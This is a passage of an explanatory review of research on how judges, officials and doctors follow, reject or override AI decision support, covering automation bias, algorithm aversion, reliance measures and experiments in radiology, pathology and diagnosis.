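# How people follow, reject and overrule AI decision support, and why the effects have to be measured in real use

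## What does it mean to follow, reject or overrule AI advice?

Decision support is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges, doctors, caseworkers and managers all use it. The software may be a large neural network or a short points table. Either way, it affects a defendant or a patient only through the judgment of the person using it, which is the subject here.

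At a bail hearing, for example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial or hold them in jail. Software uses the defendant's age, past arrests and missed court dates to estimate the chance that, if released, they will skip the trial or commit a new offence. The judge sees the estimate as a number from 1 to 10, hears the lawyers, and rules.

### From the score to the defendant

This chain has four links: the system's output, what the judge sees of it, the judge's decision, and what then happens to the defendant. Researchers in medical computing call such a sequence an information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records during unscheduled care*, a review of shared health records, uses one that starts with a clinician opening the record and ends with a change in the patient's outcome. Each step depends on the one before but doesn't guarantee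 the next, so an accurate system can still fail at any of them.

An accurate risk score may still predict something other than what the judge wants to know. A score for the chance of any missed court date, for example, does not distinguish defendants who forgot the date from those who fled the country. The way a score is displayed can also mislead. A court's form might label a 20 per cent chance of a missed hearing "high risk" because most defendants score lower. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably abscond" would then be wrong, even though the software's estimate was correct.

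At the decision, the judge may ignore a correct score or go along with a wrong one. The score may also simply confirm what the judge was going to do anyway, in which case it has done nothing for anybody. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, puts this point in the terms of decision theory. The value of information (VoI) is a difference between two expected utilities (EU), where an expected utility is roughly the worth of a result multiplied by its probability:

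VoI = EU(new course of action) − EU(existing course of action)

The value of information (VoI) is zero if the information does not change the decision, however accurate it is. When a fallible human makes the decision, VoI can also be negative, because a score may lead the judge to change a good decision to a bad one.

A better decision can still fail to improve outcomes at the last step of the chain, as when a judge releases a defendant on condition of supervision but the county has no supervisor free. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* uses the same value chain for medical AI, partly because it separates process results from clinical ones. In a courthouse, the process result is how many defendants the judges jail. The outcomes are how many of the released defendants come back for trial, how many of them commit an offence,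 and how many of those in jail lose a job while they wait. A score can greatly change the number of defendants jailed without improving any of these outcomes.

### Overriding, and being right to

An override, or veto, is a decision that goes against the system's recommendation. If the tool recommends release and the judge orders detention, anyone with the court's records can count that as an override. Following is harder to identify, because a judge who releases a defendant with a low score may have relied on the score or may never have looked at it.

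Whether the judge followed the advice is a separate question from whether the judge chose well. Over-reliance means following advice that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the person should have followed. The same judge can do both in one morning, accepting a bad score and rejecting a good one, so it is often inaccurate to say that someone trusts the tool too much. Researchers have formulas for measuring over-reliance and under-reliance, but all of them need a standard for when a person should have followed the advice.

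The usual argument for letting a person make the final decision is that the person may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the system lacks. This argument also underlies legal duties of human oversight. For example, the software may count three missed court dates, but the defence lawyer explains that the defendant was in hospital for all three. A judge who overrides a high risk score for that reason is using the system as its designers would hope. But many things that feel like private information, such as a defendant's sullen manner in court, predict nothing.

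If people use their private information well, they and the system may reach complementarity, meaning that the two together do better than either does alone. A tool can help a person without meeting this standard. Suppose a judge alone makes the right call in 70 cases out of 100, the score alone would get 75 right, and the judge with the score gets 73. The score has helped the judge, but the court would have made fewer mistakes by following the score in every case, at least if "the right call" captures everything the court cares about.

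Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, either without checking it against other information or despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

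Both errors can happen at the bail hearing. Suppose a clerk has merged two people's records, and the software gives a first-time defendant a 9. The paper file on the bench shows no previous arrests, but the judge orders detention anyway. This is an error of commission. In the next case the score is a 2 and no warning appears on the screen. The judge does not read the file and so misses a recent threat against a witness, which is an error of omission. In both cases the judge had contrary evidence within reach. If nothing in the courtroom contradicted a wrong score, a judge who followed it had bad luck rather than a bias.

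### Where the ideas came from

The oldest strand of this research compared people with formulas and did not examine advice. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess, who had scored 3,000 offenders by tallying how many of 21 factors counted for or against success on parole, a recognisable forerunner of the bail score. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that three prison psychiatrists who made the same forecasts were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure, and left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided.

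By 1954 about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with those of statistical methods, and the psychologist Paul Meehl collected them in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In essentially all of them the statistical method did as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies. The statistical method did better in 64, the expert did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64.

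These numbers count more heavily against human judgment because in most of the studies the experts had all the information used in the formula, and more. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reviewing their personality scores, an interest inventory and an eight-page personal record. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. So having information that the formula lacks does not necessarily improve a person's forecast. But the tally compares people's forecasts with a formula's, so it does not establish what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and can accept or reject it.

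Engineers came to that question through machines that already ran the process and left a person to watch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they do not use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the automatic control fails, which is also when the job is hardest. People are also poor at watching for rare faults, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Finally, a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, a task Bainbridge called "impossible". A judge who must vet a score computed from thousands of past cases is in a similar position, but has one advantage over the plant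 operator, since the judge may know things that the software does not take in.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse is over-relying on it, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for the effects on the people who work with the automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

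Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the predicted event is rare. Suppose that 10 defendants in 1,000 will commit a violent offence if released. An alarm that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will go off 108 times, and 99 of those alarms will be false. A judge who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will sooner or later ignore one of the nine correct warnings.

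The best-known demonstration of automation bias came two years later, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). In a simple flight simulation, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events, and the aided students missed 41 per cent of these, against 3 per cent for students with no aid. On six other events it gave a false prompt, which the students followed about 65 per cent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the screen.

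These figures are quoted far more often than the overall result of the same experiment. According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events that the aid missed. Over all 100 events, according to Skitka, the aided students responded correctly to about 89 and the unaided ones to about 84. The aid therefore improved performance overall, even though it made people much worse in the cases where it failed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar mixture in a medical task, where participants made errors of both types but prescribing errors fell sharply when the alerts were correct.

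The effect also appeared among pilots, not just students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people can also defer too little. In five studies with about 2,400 participants, people forecast how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. They chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, and in the airline task the humans' error was nearly double the model's. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had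 seen it miss, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This held even for most of those who had just seen it beat the human, although in one study the drop among them was small enough to be chance. Seeing a human make larger errors did not put people off the human in the same way.

"Algorithm aversion" came to mean a general tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that would be accepted from a person. That claim is broader than the original experiments support, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested it directly. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were given an estimate of 163 pounds (one pound off his true weight), and guessed again. On average, they moved 45 per cent of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. When participants had to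 choose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 per cent did.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people with no experience of the model also tended to favour it or were indifferent. Plausibly, people start out fairly willing to take an algorithm's advice and become less willing after seeing it make mistakes. What they hear about its record also matters. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined data that other researchers had taken as proof of patients' aversion to medical AI, and found that patients preferred the AI when they knew it outperformed the human.

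Logg and colleagues also tested 70 professionals who made forecasts as part of their work in US national security. These experts heavily discounted advice whether it came from people or an algorithm, and when offered an algorithm's advice, they were less accurate than lay people who had listened to it. This looks more like confidence in their own judgment than dislike of machines, though the difference would matter little to a defendant whose judge discounted accurate advice for either reason.

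It is unclear whether the judge at the bail hearing will rely on the score too little or too much. The judge is an expert, which suggests too little reliance, but is also busy and sees a score in every case, which suggests too much. The judge will mostly see the score fail in one direction, because a released defendant who commits a robbery makes the news, while nobody finds out that a jailed one would have come to trial without committing a crime. Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer with a few dollars at stake, and their decisions affected nobody's future. The results therefore don't show which tendency is stronger in real work, or how to find out.

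## How can one tell whether people rely on AI too much or too little?

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

A court can use its ordinary records to compute how often judges agree with an AI tool, without running an experiment or knowing which decisions were right. But this rate is a poor measure of reliance. If a tool recommends release for 80 per cent of defendants, a judge who releases 80 per cent without opening the tool's report will agree with it in about 68 per cent of cases by chance.

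To find out whether the advice changed anything, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual method is to ask twice. The person decides, sees the advice, and decides again. Cases in which the first answer already matches the advice then drop out, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. The remaining cases give the switch rate:

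switch rate = cases in which the person changes to the advised answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the advice

For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

One measure of reliance divides how far people move from their first guess by the gap between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, which gives a score of 0.45. That was the average for algorithmic advice in Logg and colleagues' experiment. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It also ignores direction, so someone who moved away from the advice, from 143 to 134, would score 0.45 too.

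None of these three measures takes into account which answers were correct, so they cannot show whether the person relied too much or too little on the AI. Whether switching to the adviser's answer 90 per cent of the time is sensible depends on how often the adviser is right in disputed cases.

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easier than measuring how often they follow it, but it is not a good substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation.

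### Two ratios for two kinds of mistake

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how well people accept good advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) how well they resist bad advice:

RAIR = cases in which the person switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

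RSR = cases in which the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Both ratios require the person's first answer and the correct answer. In many jobs, nobody ever learns the correct answer for some cases, such as whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial.

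Either ratio can mislead on its own. Someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100 per cent and an RAIR of zero. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch scores 50 per cent on both. If a person switches equally often whether the advice is good or bad, the two ratios add up to 100 per cent, so only the amount above 100 per cent is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

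This matters for the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios. About 200 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers had picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who saw only the verdict, RAIR was 29.6 per cent and RSR 71.9 per cent, so they switched to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time. They mostly ignored the AI and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, distinguished somewhat better, switching to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.6 per cent of the time.

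Recording a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. People may stick to an answer once they have committed to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the low RAIR they measured. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions the user sees the case and the recommendation together, so there is no first answer to record. Researchers can instead estimate it with a statistical model of how people decide similar cases unaided, but the measure then depends on the model's accuracy.

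### A thousand cases

Suppose an official decides 1,000 applications for a benefit with the help of software that recommends granting or refusing each one, and that auditors later establish the right answers. The software is right in 850 cases. The official alone would be right in 750. With the software, the official accepts 95 per cent of the right advice and 80 per cent of the wrong advice. (The half-cases below are averages.)

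| | Official accepts | Official overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 807.5 (right decision) | 42.5 (wrong decision) | 850 |
| Advice is wrong | 120 (wrong decision) | 30 (right decision) | 150 |
| Total | 927.5 | 72.5 | 1,000 |

The final decisions are right in 807.5 + 30 = 837.5 cases, which is 87.5 more than the official would get right alone and 12.5 fewer than the software would.

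It is hard to say whether this official relies on the software too much or too little. Accepting 120 of 150 wrong recommendations looks like over-reliance, but the official would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which looks like under-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments, where people did worse than the AI alone and yet lost accuracy mostly by accepting its mistakes.

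The official shows some skill, being four times as likely to override wrong advice (20 per cent) as right advice (5 per cent). But right advice is nearly six times as common, so only 30 of the 72.5 overrides, about 41 per cent, are correct. The official therefore follows most of the wrong advice and still overrides too often, given how well they choose what to override.

Whether the official's checking helps therefore depends on how accurate the software is. If the software were right in only 800 cases, the same official would override 40 right and 40 wrong recommendations, and would get as many cases right as the software alone. If it were right in 900, the official would override 45 right and 20 wrong recommendations, and the loss would grow to 25 cases. When an organisation upgrades its software without improving the checking, a human check that used to help can start to do harm.

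The table does not include the official's first answers, so calculating the other measures requires assuming that the official's unaided mistakes are unrelated to the software's and that the official never abandons an answer they share. The official and the software then initially disagree in 325 cases, of which the software is right in 212.5 and the official in 112.5. The same behaviour gives an agreement rate of 93 per cent, a switch rate of 78 per cent, an RAIR of 80 per cent and an RSR of 27 per cent. In another 37.5 cases, both are wrong from the start. These cases are among the 120 wrong recommendations that the official accepted, but the advice did not cause the mistakes.

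### When does overriding pay?

Each correct override adds one right decision compared with accepting every AI recommendation, and each wrong override removes one. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding improves decisions only when more than half of the overrides are right. Schoeffer and colleagues state this as a formal condition for people to improve on an AI, and their re-analysis of earlier experiments includes cases that meet it and cases that don't. In one condition of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants overrode about 14 per cent of the recommendations and only 29 per cent of those overrides were right, so they did worse than the AI. In an experiment by Schoeffer, participants who received no explanations overrode 40 per cent of the recommendations. About 53 per cent of these overrides were right, and accuracy rose from 57.1 to 59.5 per cent.

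A person can also do slightly better than the AI by luck. Suppose an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random and overrides the other three. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has an 18 per cent chance of getting more cases right than the AI.

Errors rarely cost the same. Let A be the cost of accepting wrong advice and R the cost of rejecting right advice. Overriding then pays when

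share of overrides that are right > R ÷ (A + R)

If accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold is one half. If it is four times as harmful, the threshold drops to one fifth, and the official's 41 per cent is well above that.

In practice, though, the harm from an error usually depends on the decision. Suppose that wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly granting one. When the software recommends refusal, an override is worthwhile if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. When the software recommends granting the benefit, an override needs more than an 80 per cent chance. The official's overrides would be worthwhile if they all granted benefits that the software would have refused, but harmful if they all refused benefits that it would have granted. An audit that pools the two kinds of override would miss this difference.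 The weighted score that Schoeffer and colleagues suggest for unequal errors would miss it too, because it can penalise accepting wrong advice more than rejecting right advice but does not separate refusals from grants.

A rise in accuracy also does not show that people have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because people who simply follow a mostly accurate system more often will make more right decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

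### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues use decision theory to separate the loss caused by following the AI at the wrong overall rate from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level, also called the switch rate, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who must also choose between the two answers but knows how often each is right in cases of that kind.

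To apply this to the benefit office, suppose that 120 of the 325 disputed applications rest on foreign documents, which the software reads badly. In these, the official's own answer is right 84 times and the software's 36 times. In the other 205, the software is right 176.5 times. Four scores then matter:

- Always following the software gives 850 right decisions. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline, the best result available without looking at individual cases.
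- The ideal decision-maker trusts the official on foreign documents and the software on everything else, and gets 898 right. This is the rational benchmark.
- An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the software as often as the official does, in 78 per cent of disputes rather than the ideal 63 per cent, would get 879 right.
- The official gets 837.5 right.

The official thus falls 60.5 decisions short of the benchmark. Of these, 19 come from relying on the software too often (reliance loss), and 41.5 come from overriding it on the wrong applications (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 48 decisions that separate the benchmark from the baseline, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

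The official does over-rely on the software, but the larger problem is choosing badly what to override. A manager who told the official to trust the software less, without saying where, might well make things worse, because more overrides as poorly chosen as the present ones would produce more wrong decisions. Telling the official about the foreign documents would address the larger problem. Measuring the loss in decisions also shows when relying on the software too much or too little hardly matters. If the official and the software were equally accurate on every kind of application, for example, any level of reliance would do equally well.

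Guo and colleagues re-analysed three experiments in this way. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. In a 2019 study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted re-arrest. Those who gave their own answer first came closer to the ideal reliance level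 but were slightly worse at picking the right cases, which is further evidence that the two-step method changes the behaviour it is used to measure.

The main weakness of the approach is the benchmark. When every case is different, nobody knows how often each side is right in cases of that kind. Guo and colleagues used an upper bound for their main results, which in effect assumes the ideal decision-maker knows who turned out to be right in each case. In the benefit office, this would raise the benchmark from 898 to 962.5 and count the whole increase as extra loss by the official. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, but the size of a discrimination loss still depends on how finely the analyst divides the cases. The method also requires the person's unaided answer and assumes that the person chooses one of two answers, not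 a compromise between them.

### Following wrong advice for good reasons

Even the ideal decision-maker in the benefit office makes mistakes. In the 205 ordinary disputes, following the software is the best policy, but it leads to a wrong decision 28.5 times. These all count as over-reliance under RSR, because the official's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. But nothing in the file distinguished these applications from the 176.5 in which the software was right. Overriding the software in all 205 would have been far less accurate.

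Fok and Weld, whose work Guo and colleagues build on, distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was the better bet given what the person could know. The difference is clearest when the outcome depends partly on chance. If one in ten defendants with a certain score misses trial, a judge who follows advice to release all ten has not over-relied on it in the case of the one who misses trial. By the same reasoning, overriding advice can be a bad decision even when it happens to turn out well.

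Strategy grading should not excuse every mistake, since what a person could know includes what they could easily have checked. In Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation, students who followed a false prompt could have checked it against gauges they knew to be reliable, so they were mistaken by either standard. Most real cases fall between that simulation and the benefit office, because checking is possible but takes time. Whether it is worth the time depends on how often it would reveal an error and how serious the error would be.

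### What researchers measure in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, published from 2020 to 2025, that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported a rate of over-reliance, and only 8 reported a rate of under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Twenty recorded participants' first answers before showing them the AI's advice in at least part of the study.

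The experiments used three competing definitions of over-reliance. In the traditional one, accepting any wrong advice is over-reliance. The definition of Schemmer and colleagues excludes cases in which the person was already wrong. Under the third, which measures how far technology dominates its user, replacing a wrong answer with right advice is "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two count it as a success. The official in the benefit office over-relies in 80 per cent of cases on the traditional definition (120 of 150 wrong recommendations) and in 73 per cent on Schemmer's (82.5 of 112.5). With the formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis, which divides by all initial disagreements, the figure is 25 per cent (82.5 of 325). Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same denominator.

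The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and few tracked how reliance changes with repeated use.

These formulas all assume a single recommendation that the person accepts or rejects, which makes them hard to apply to language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot may argue for both options, or give good reasons for a bad conclusion, and that its influence builds up over many turns. A caseworker who drafts a report with a chatbot may keep its framing but reject its facts. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version, tracking how users' positions shift during a conversation, and planting errors to see who checks. They also suggest defining over-reliance as relying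 on the model and failing to get the desired outcome. This definition would help where no answer is clearly correct, but it again judges reliance by outcomes, so it would count a sensible decision to rely on the model as over-reliance if it ended badly.

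## What do controlled experiments show about bad advice followed and good advice refused?

Since Skitka's flight simulation, researchers have run similar tests on working professionals, mostly doctors, in which about 30 to 50 per cent of the advice was wrong. The harm they report depends heavily on whether they compared people who got wrong advice with people who got no advice or with people who got right advice.

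### When the advice is wrong

In the most quoted of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought an AI had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

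A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers look for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once alone and once with an AI that raised some false alarms. The table gives both sets of results by the readers' level of experience.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, reading alone | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, with the AI |
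|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both the mammography and aneurysm studies, but it protected the most senior readers completely only in the aneurysm study. That result is based on 30 readings per group, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The "low" experience group in the mammography study consisted of 11 radiologists who had been reading mammograms for an average of only five months, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

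The drop from about 80 to 20 per cent overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. The experiment measured only the 60-point difference between the two. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60 per cent of the images correctly alone, for example, then wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20.

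A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tested how a commercial AI tool affected people reading mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers judged 60 cases unaided and judged them again with the tool six weeks later. The tool missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 cases without cancer. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the tool, a large increase in errors of omission.

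On the false alarms, cancer-free mammograms that the tool had marked as suspicious, the readers did better with the tool than without it. Their specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 per cent. The tool gave each mark a score out of 100 and displayed marks that scored as little as 10. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did when they saw the tool's three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, some of the advice that the researchers counted as wrong was useful.

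The team also tracked the readers' eye movements. On the cancers the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. A change this small seems unlikely to explain a 32-point loss, and some readers probably looked at the right place and decided that what they saw was harmless.

Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing made-up AI output. Correct advice raised correct diagnoses of everyday cases from 73.6 to 86.8 per cent. Wrong advice lowered correct diagnoses by 24 points, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

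Newer work extends these findings to language models, which give advice as an argument rather than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

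That figure is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of the participants in each group looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The comparison group had correct answers to consult, so part of the gap comes from the help it received. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage. In a 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw cues about how accurate the advice was.

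### Advice that hides its own errors

In all of these experiments, the doctors had to spot the error in the case in front of them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice over time that a system was wrong. In two experiments, 223 physicians recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as hardly sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

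In the first experiment (105 physicians), 70 per cent of treated patients recovered, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients. The physicians treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

The recovery rates help explain this mistake. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48 per cent of the rest. The labels therefore appeared correct, but only because the physicians had acted on them. To notice the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

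In the second experiment (118 physicians), 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the labels no longer matched any difference in recovery. The physicians still treated 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality, which arises when people see many treatments and many recoveries together. At these rates, a typical physician would see about 16 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 8 in the second. Someone who counts these recoveries without comparing them with how untreated patients fared will conclude that the drug works and that the labels are right.

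It was sensible for the physicians to start by trusting the AI, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. But this justifies their early treatment decisions better than the ratings they gave after 60 patients. In the first experiment, how reliable they thought the AI was made no measurable difference to how closely they followed its labels.

### When wrong advice and better results go together

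*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI with its natural errors. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

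With the AI, the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumour cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25 per cent tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing is unreliable below that level. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25 per cent threshold. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong.

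The two results are compatible. If the true figure is 26 per cent, an expert who moves from 32 to 24 per cent cuts the error from six points to two but ends up on the wrong side of the threshold. Whether the AI helped these experts depends on how the estimate will be used.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. A harmful switch requires the AI to be wrong and the expert to have been right at first. Most of the 560 estimates didn't meet both conditions, so 7 per cent is not the chance that an expert follows wrong advice. Counting only the estimates that did would give a higher rate. Some of the switches might have happened anyway, since the same expert's estimates vary from one fortnight to the next, and no expert did the task twice without the AI.

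The experts made 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown, but time pressure made these switches worse, raising their average error from 19.4 points to 27.8. The experts also moved further towards the AI when rushed, 54 per cent of the way instead of 48. Rosbach and colleagues describe this pull as anchoring, a bias towards a number one has just seen. But it is sensible to move halfway towards a second opinion as good as one's own, so the 48 per cent is not in itself a sign of bias. It is more worrying that the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though they moved less.

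### When the advice is right

The best evidence on how people waste good advice comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities for each disease, the patient's clinical history (such as vital signs and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan), or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

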